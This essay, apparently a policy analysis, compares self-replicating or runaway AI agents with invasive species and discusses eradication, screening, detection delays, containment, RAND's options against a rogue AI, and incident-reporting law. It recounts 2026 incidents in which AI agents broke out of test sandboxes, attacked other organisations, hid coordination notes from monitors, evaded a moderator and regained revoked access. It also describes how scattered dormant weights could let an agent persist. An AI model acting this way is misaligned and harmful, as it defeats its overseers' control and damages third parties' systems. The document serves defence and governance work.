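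The reply also cites Palisade's experiment as an example of unauthorised self-copying. This overstates the result, because the researchers had instructed the agents to copy a model. The experiment is evidence that agents can do this, but only weak evidence about whether they would start without being told to.

Boudry adds that AI has been under human selection for its whole history, unlike a virus that evolved in the wild. The failure of most domestic rabbits on the Australian mainland offers some support for this argument, but the success of feral pigs is a reason not to rely on it.

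Open weights fall between the two scenarios, because thousands of people can modify and copy the same model. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry compares it to medieval crops, which many farmers bred for their own purposes, and regards a criminal who selects for evasion as another breeder. He is right that this counts as breeding, but an agent bred to evade removal would be as hard to remove as one that evolved to do so.

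In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction until someone can measure it. They suggest checking whether a system can create new instances, pass on changes such as memories or code, generate variation, and reach tools or computing power outside itself, and whether it faces selection.

### Does imperfect control breed better escapers?

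Müller and colleagues claim that any imperfect control of AI reproduction will favour the systems best able to escape it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of their paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this with bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

Suppose agents occupy 10,000 machines and would triple every week if left alone, but defenders remove 90 per cent of them each week. If the agents are identical, their number falls by 70 per cent a week, and after eight weeks the expected number is below one. Now suppose 100 of the 10,000 have an inherited behaviour that makes them harder to detect, so defenders remove only half of those each week. The evasive agents grow by 50 per cent a week, reaching about 2,600 after eight weeks.

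Selection needs inherited differences, and exact copies of a file have none. A population descended from one unmodified model could not evolve resistance unless something changed the copies. Agents can leave notes for their successors, rewrite their instructions or switch to a newer model, and any of these might introduce differences. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) suggests an AI system could find useful code elsewhere and incorporate it, much as bacteria pick up resistance genes from other bacteria. Such changes could be deliberate improvements, so they might arrive much faster than helpful mutations in animals.

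The claim is still too strong as a general rule. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry mentions smallpox as the one infectious disease that people have eradicated. The vaccination campaign didn't reach everyone, but it reduced transmission enough for the virus to die out before it could evolve resistance to the vaccine. Imperfect control can succeed if it makes every variant decline and eliminates them all before a resistant one appears.

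Müller and colleagues conclude that people must keep complete, central control of AI reproduction. *Robot Evolution* had proposed something similar for robots in 2021, with a few reproduction centres that people could shut down. Boudry agrees that feral AI would probably be very hard to eradicate. He disagrees mainly about how soon it might appear and how much harm it would do.

### Releasing the same system twice

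An AI population could return after a successful removal if anyone kept a copy of the weights. Unlike seeds in the soil, a stored file does not normally start by itself, and it does not lose its ability to run with age.

A second release might spread less than the first because defenders would have closed the weaknesses that the agents used. Cleaning up after a computer worm usually involves patching the machines, whereas removing rabbits from a field leaves it just as suitable for rabbits. This protection would last only until someone found a new weakness or gave the agents a better model.

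A critical population size offers less protection against deliberate release than against accidents. Someone who wants to release 1,000 rabbits has to obtain them all first, but someone with one model file and enough stolen computing power could start 1,000 agents on the same day. Those agents could then begin above a threshold that a single escaped agent would never reach.

### The differences that matter most

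The comparison is weakest where AI populations have no counterpart to an animal's body or habitat.

| Feature of an AI population | Whom it helps | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Needs electricity, chips and networks that people run | Defenders | People can cut the supply |
| Runs on software that people can update | Defenders | One fix can protect many machines at once |
| Copies exactly | Mostly the hazard | Every copy is as capable as the original, with no need for a mate |
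| Can survive as stored weights | The hazard | The file doesn't age |
| Can plan | The hazard | Agents may anticipate a search and prepare for it |
| Can share what it learns | The hazard | One agent's discovery can help all the others |
| Has no geographic edge | The hazard | Copies can appear on distant machines within hours |

The defenders' greatest advantage is that AI agents need infrastructure, which defenders can switch off, unlike the grass that rabbits eat. But agents on captured machines share power and network connections with the machines' owners, so cutting the supply may also cut off a hospital or a million homes. An eradication crew faces a similar constraint when it can't drop poison on an island because people live there. Defenders could cut the supply freely only where they can isolate the agents from everyone else.

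Exact copying can also give every agent the same weakness, so that a detection method that finds one can find them all. A trap that catches one feral pig, by contrast, may not catch its sister. Agents that modify themselves to escape a shared weakness lose some of the reliability of exact copying.

Planning and shared learning are harder to offset. A wary pig learns from a trap it has seen, but its companions learn only if they are nearby. Crawley and Tanaka describe how OpenAI's agents used a message board to share weaknesses and coordinate their attack on Hugging Face, an AI company, in 2026. Defenders who found such a channel could expose the whole group, but only if they found it before the agents moved elsewhere.

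Fences and buffer zones are useless on the open internet because it has no geographic edge. Some networks do have boundaries, however, and a company that isolates its machines creates something like an island. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a summary of METR's work, agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them robust against active attempts to shut them down. The outlook is less hopeful for hidden groups of agents outside these companies. Shutting them all down would probably be impractical, according to a METR analysis summarised in PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*.

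### The six eradication criteria

Bomford and O'Brien's six criteria for eradication give different results for those two settings. The table applies them to two hypothetical populations. One is a closed model running without permission on its developer's servers, with no copy of its weights anywhere else. The other is an open model spreading among household devices.

| Criterion | Closed model on its developer's servers | Open model on household devices |
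|---|---|---|
| 1. Removal outpaces increase at every density | Met: the developer can stop the machines | Unknown: nobody has measured removal of such agents |
| 2. No immigration | Met, while the weights stay inside | Unmet: anyone with the file can start again |
| 3. Every reproducing copy is at risk | Met: the developer controls every machine | Unmet: no one can reach every device |
| 4. Copies can be detected at low density | Unknown: they may resemble authorised agents | Unknown: few people monitor home networks |
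| 5. Benefits exceed costs | Met, if a shutdown is brief | Unknown: it depends on the harm and the cost per device |
| 6. The social and political setting allows it | Met: one company can decide | Unknown: it needs many companies and countries |

The first three criteria are essential, so eradication looks feasible for the closed model and infeasible for the open one. The closed model's ratings depend on its weights staying private. If someone steals the weights, the second criterion fails immediately, and the third may fail soon afterwards.

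An organisation could still clear the open model from its own network and keep watching for new arrivals, as managers do with foxes in a nature reserve. Defenders could also reduce the model's worldwide population to a level that does little damage. Both efforts would have to be permanent, since the model could return at any time.

### Does the conclusion follow?

Even if eradication is infeasible, permanent management might be good enough. Boudry points out that people have fought computer viruses for decades without a catastrophe, and he expects a similar arms race with feral AI. He adds that parasites almost never kill off their hosts and that biological viruses often become less lethal.

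Invasive species give little support to that optimism. Parasites and hosts that have lived together for a long time have had time to adapt to each other, but introduced species often meet animals with no defences against them and have helped cause many extinctions. Myxoma virus did weaken in Australia, yet it still killed most rabbits that lacked resistance. The record of computer viruses is more relevant to AI, though most viruses could not devise a new attack when the old one failed.

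How much to spend on prevention therefore depends on a harm that nobody can estimate well. Müller and colleagues appeal to the version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

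Boudry replies that this ignores what people lose by rejecting a technology. He argues that excessive caution about nuclear power led to deaths from air pollution, and that several countries suspended a COVID-19 vaccine over blood clots even though the disease caused far more clots. He concedes that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment.

The words "cost-effective" leave room for both concerns, because some preventive measures burden legitimate users far more than others. Stopping the publication of all open weights would take useful tools away from many people who would never misuse them. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both Boudry and Müller's team support, would affect legitimate users very little.

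## Preventing, noticing and removing runaway AI systems

A ban on releasing self-replicating agents is simple to apply when an agent was built to replicate itself. Most developers release models for other reasons, so a regulator who wanted to block only the dangerous models would have to identify them before release. Quarantine officials have the same difficulty with plants, because most of the species nurseries ask to import are harmless.

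### Screening species before import

Suppose importers want to bring in 1,000 plant species, of which 20 would become invasive. Officials screen them with a test that rejects 85 per cent of the invasive species and accepts 85 per cent of the harmless ones. The test would reject 17 of the 20 invasive species and 147 of the 980 harmless ones, so only about one in ten rejected species would have become invasive.

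This is the *base-rate problem*: when few candidates are dangerous, even a fairly good test produces mostly false alarms. The test is still worth using if the harm from 17 invaders exceeds the value of 147 harmless plants, so an invader has to do at least 8.6 times as much harm as a harmless plant does good. That ratio depends heavily on how common invaders are:

| Invaders per 1,000 species | Invaders caught | Harmless species rejected | Ratio of harm to value at which the test pays |
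|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 150 | 176 |
| 20 | 17 | 147 | 8.6 |
| 250 | 213 | 113 | 0.5 |

The last row roughly matches the vertebrates that people moved between Europe and North America, about a quarter of which became invasive.

Australia has screened new plants since 1997 with a weed risk assessment of 49 questions about matters such as climate, seed dispersal and whether the plant is a weed elsewhere. Officials reject plants with high scores, accept those with low scores and study the rest further. When Pheloung, Williams and Halloy (1999) tested the assessment on 370 plants already in Australia, it accepted no serious weeds outright and rejected only 7 per cent of the harmless plants. At that rate, officials would wrongly reject about 69 of the 980 harmless species in the example instead of 147. The assessment probably did better in this trial than it would on new plants, since experts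 already knew how the trial plants had behaved.

In *When to ignore advice* (1999), Smith, Lonsdale and Fortune argued from the base-rate problem that officials should disregard the assessment unless a weed does at least eight times as much harm as a harmless plant does good. But in 2007, Keller, Lodge and Finnoff used an economic model of Australia's ornamental plant trade to estimate that screening would save the country about US$1.67 billion over 50 years, even after subtracting lost sales of harmless plants. A bad weed can cost farmers money indefinitely, while a gardener who can't buy one shrub will usually buy another.

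### Testing AI models before release

Nobody knows the base rate of dangerous AI models. No released model is known to have started a self-sustaining population, but the failed rabbit releases before 1859 show that such a record is weak evidence about a new kind of release. If one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the first row of the table would apply to a developer using the 85 per cent test. Holding back every model that failed would be worthwhile only if a dangerous release did at least 176 times as much harm as a harmless one did good. With a test that was 99 per cent accurate both ways, the ratio would fall to about 10, so better tests would help a lot.

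The most useful question when assessing a plant's risk is whether it has been a weed elsewhere. A new model has no such record, although its predecessors do. A developer could build one by offering the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights, or by enlarging groups of agents gradually, as Crawley and Tanaka recommend. The record would be incomplete, because people who hold the weights can do things that a hosted service blocks.

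Users can also train away an open model's refusals and connect it to new tools within days, whereas a plant stays much the same after it passes quarantine. Tests of open weights therefore have to cover what people could turn the model into, which means removing its refusals before testing.

Tests before release can also miss dangerous behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic's evaluators gave Claude models hacking exercises that were supposed to have no internet connection but did, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic admits in its later assessment that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. Its researchers then rebuilt one exercise as a simulation, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models acted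 harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated.

An error of this kind matters more for open-weight models, because a company can withdraw a closed model and restrict access to its weights. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company shut down the models involved and moved their weights to restricted storage. Z.ai could not do the same with GLM-5.2, because its weights are open.

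The case for open release is still strong. People can run an open model without sending their data to a company, and can keep using it if the company raises its prices or closes. Outside researchers can also examine it. Palisade and Anthropic used open models to measure self-replication, and much of what the public knows about the risk comes from that work. Keeping weights closed is also not complete protection, because the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were running inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests and research.

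Supporters of open release can also point out that most new models add little risk because similar weights are already public, just as one more rabbit makes no difference in a country full of them. The exception is a model that can do something no other open model can, such as GLM-5.2 in Anthropic's copying test. The argument for delaying release is therefore strongest for the few most capable models, and a rule limited to them would leave nearly all open releases unaffected.

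### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

The incidents below are the best available record of how quickly people notice an AI agent acting without permission. None of them involved a self-sustaining population, because the agents ran on computing power that their developers supplied and would have stopped if the developers had switched it off.

| Incident | Began | Developer found it | Delay |
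|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet and attack Hugging Face | 8 July | 19–20 July | 11–12 days |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April (earliest) | 24 July | 12–16 weeks for the earliest |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January | August | 6–8 months |

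The first delay looks short because it is counted from a late date. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents began leaving each other notes on an internal software server in mid-May, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in that server to get onto the internet. An internal team saw some of this around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. Counting from 26 May, OpenAI took about eight weeks to connect what its agents were doing with an attack on another company.

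OpenAI's monitoring had therefore worked several times before July, but the staff who saw the alerts did not recognise what they meant. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the message board's significance. An agency has the same problem when it finds a new beetle but files the specimen without recognising the threat, and it can't solve that problem with better traps.

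In the Medicare case, 88 days passed between an AI agent's breach of a public statistics portal and the portal's closure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, an agent researching medical spending got into the portal and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It took another 29 days to email the responsible agency, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff read it a day and a half later. The agency took the portal offline on 15 September, five days after the email was sent.

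OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a hearing that the agency might never have found the breach by itself (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). Australia's prime minister complained about OpenAI's delay, but added that investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the agent (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

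Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search 141,006 old test runs. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, where the fourth incident had occurred. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. The first search resembles a feral pig hunt that covers its assigned zone well, but the zone leaves out some of the pigs.

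A volunteer moderator noticed much faster on DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki. OpenAI agents began posting there on 24 May and the moderator spotted them on 2 June, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. The agents eventually made more than 15,000 edits, Fortune (2026) reports, many of them sharing tips on hacking and on hiding from human monitors. Unlike feral pigs, which can't work out the order in which crews will search, the agents saw that the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically and made backups with names beginning with ZZZ.

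On 28 July, monitoring at the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers by OpenAI models. According to OpenAI, staff contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Automatic checks at the Python Package Index, a public library of software, removed a malicious package about an hour after Claude Mythos 5 uploaded it, but 15 systems had already run it.

These delays can't simply be applied to a replicating population. If nobody removed any copies, a population that doubled every three days would grow from one copy to about 13 in 11 days and about 262,000 in 54 days, and the traffic from that many would be hard to miss. But OpenAI and Anthropic had complete logs of what their agents did, and nobody would have such logs for copies on household devices. The table also leaves out any incidents that nobody has found yet, so the typical delay may be longer than it suggests.

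### Containment first, then neutralisation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes a two-step plan for the period after detection, covering only cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The first step, containment, stops the system from operating freely by cutting off something it needs, such as data centres, networks or electricity. The second, neutralisation, removes the system before anyone restores what they cut off, because otherwise it would start operating freely again.

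OpenAI's July incident is a small example of this. On 5 July, staff took the compromised server offline, and over two days they removed a shared password and blocked the routes they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw and had rebuilt their message board by hiding notes in folder names. Many of these agents ran on a model that had been trained while the first board existed.

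Gruetzemacher recommends different responses to accidents and adversarial systems. An accident, such as a group of agents driving each other into a spiral of trades, stops when something breaks the link between the agents, so he recommends automatic *circuit breakers*, like the rules that halt a stock exchange when prices plunge. An adversarial system adapts to what people do, so he recommends stepping up the response in stages and keeping each measure until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The stages are isolating particular systems, then shutting down networks and groups of data centres, and finally shutting down power and industry.

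Automatic breakers bring back the base-rate problem. Suppose detectors check 1,000 networks every day and each check has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm. That produces about 37 false alarms a year, so if there is one real incident a year, nearly every shutdown will be a mistake. Mistaken shutdowns are tolerable when the breaker isolates a single data centre for an hour, but not when it disconnects a country. Gruetzemacher therefore advises against using breakers for the most drastic measures, except perhaps in extreme circumstances.

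His plan leaves detection and verification out of scope. That is a large omission because the stages depend on officials knowing what they are facing, and in 2026 OpenAI took weeks to understand what its own agents were doing on its own servers.

### Dormant copies

A system is hardest to neutralise when it has hidden copies of itself. Gruetzemacher describes an agent that splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program detects that people are relaxing their containment measures, it reassembles the weights and restarts the agent.

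No one has shown that an agent can scatter its weights across many devices and survive, and it is harder than it sounds. Suppose an agent divides its weights into 100 pieces and stores each on a different device. If each device has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its piece, the chance that all 100 survive is only 0.6 per cent. Storing every piece on three devices raises that to about 99 per cent. But if a clean-up reaches half the devices, three copies of each piece would almost certainly be too few, and the agent would need about ten for a 90 per cent chance of keeping every piece. Defenders could therefore destroy a scattered copy without finding every device, whereas a rabbit population can recover if a few rabbits are missed.

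This protects people only when the weights are secret. An agent based on an open model can download the weights again, so only its instructions and notes have to survive, and these could fit in a short text file.

What agents leave behind can be dangerous even if none of them meant to hide it. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in the compromised server's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Ten days later, after reporting that all workloads using that family of models had been shut down, OpenAI found one more version still running and stopped it. OpenAI controlled all the machines and was searching hard, so a clean-up across other people's machines would probably leave much more behind.

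Gruetzemacher notes that people could be nearly certain they had neutralised a runaway AI if they never lifted the containment or if they completely replaced the networks and computers. He thinks they are unlikely to do either unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

### RAND's options against a rogue AI

In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, reviewed technical options for stopping a rogue AI that had spread around the world. Gruetzemacher builds on that work and discusses the main ones:

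| Option | How it would work | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter-killer AI | An AI finds and deletes the rogue system | It may need as much freedom as its target |
| Digital vermin | Simple programs multiply and use up computing power | They may lose the competition, and someone has to remove them afterwards |
| Global internet shutdown | Operators disconnect networks everywhere | It is very hard to complete, and stored copies survive |
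| High-altitude nuclear explosions | Electromagnetic pulses disable electronics and power grids | They could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people |

The first two resemble biological control, which has worked best with specialised natural enemies that researchers tested in advance. Nobody has built or tested either proposal. Digital vermin in particular would be a second self-sustaining hazard, released in an emergency.

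The other two options would do enormous damage to people and still might not eradicate the AI, because files remain intact on disconnected computers and on disks in shielded rooms. These options make sense only to stop an AI that is about to do even greater harm, and the people responsible would have to be very sure that it is. Using either against a population of weak copies on television boxes would do far more harm than the copies themselves.

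### Living with copies that nobody can remove

Anthropic's October study of household devices advised people to prepare for replicators that cannot be removed. Gruetzemacher's scheme includes such a population, a swarm of agents spread across cloud servers and consumer devices. Each agent would be only modestly capable, but together they would be hard to eradicate.

Better security on ordinary devices would help even if only some of them had it. Suppose each copy tries to spread to ten devices before someone removes it, and succeeds on a third of those with weak security. If 40 per cent of devices are weak, each copy leaves 1.3 successors on average and the population grows. If 20 per cent are weak, it leaves 0.7 and the population dies out. The break-even point is 30 per cent. Removing copies twice as fast would have the same effect as halving the number of weak devices, so internet providers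 that quarantine infected customers can partly make up for manufacturers that neglect security.

Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on new connected products since 2024. Rules like this work slowly because people keep old devices for years. An agent that finds a new flaw can also quickly make devices vulnerable that had been secure.

Firms that rent out computing power could check who their customers are. This would hinder agents that pay for computing power but not those that hijack machines. If runaway agents are rare, most of the customers flagged would also be innocent. Suppose a million people open accounts and ten of the accounts belong to runaway agents. A check that is 99 per cent accurate would flag all or nearly all of the ten agents, along with about 10,000 innocent customers. Firms should therefore respond to a flag with a second check, such as a video call, rather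 than closing the account.

Gruetzemacher also recommends backup power and reserves of food and medicine to help society withstand a shutdown. Officials would be more willing to cut off a network when they had to, and the reserves would be useful in a storm or a war even if no AI ever escaped. He adds that these preparations might deter an AI from trying to take control. This deterrent effect is speculative and wouldn't apply to a simple replicator that doesn't estimate its chances of success.

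### Pythons and abandoned robots

*Python Hunting* (Stone and Stone, 2025) looks to Florida's law on Burmese pythons for ways to regulate objects that AI controls, such as driverless taxis and delivery robots. Pet owners and breeders probably released the first pythons. The snakes now breed in the Everglades and have devastated the native mammals. Stone and Stone fear that owners will also abandon robots that keep operating, and that the victims will find nobody to sue, or only someone who can't pay.

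They consider licences for people who invent, produce, import or own high-risk AI, along with a tag for each object, compulsory kill switches and criminal penalties for releasing one. They also discuss bounties like those Florida pays to python hunters. One of the two is general counsel to an AI security company that could benefit from some of these rules.

The comparison works well for liability but less well for persistence. A delivery robot can't build another, so an abandoned fleet shrinks as batteries fail and wheels break. Tags and kill switches are practical for a vehicle with a serial number, but anyone who holds an open model can remove them. Bounties would work worse for software than for pigs, because a dishonest bounty hunter could make a thousand new copies of an agent in an afternoon to collect more bounties, while a trapper has to feed the pigs he leaves alive for next year.

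### What the law requires of the developer

In late 2026, the law mostly requires a developer that loses control of copies of a model to report the loss. The European Union's AI Act places the strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones, whether open or closed. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

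The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that developers who sign a voluntary code of practice have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes weights leaving the developer's control, whether someone steals them or the model copies itself out. Reports go to the authorities, not the public. An incident like the one on DseWiki, where agents filled a dormant site with notes, doesn't clearly fit any category.

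The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of the incident. If a five-day rule had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 17 August instead of 10 September. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that. A developer that searches its logs less thoroughly will also find less to report.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Loss of control counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that copied itself onto a thousand television boxes without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer might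 not have to be reported.

Australia has no equivalent duty. Its government is considering compulsory reporting of cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry it would welcome compulsory reporting of these incidents.

Neither the European nor the Californian law specifies how a developer should find and delete lost copies, or who should pay if the developer can't. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall removes only the copies whose owners cooperate.
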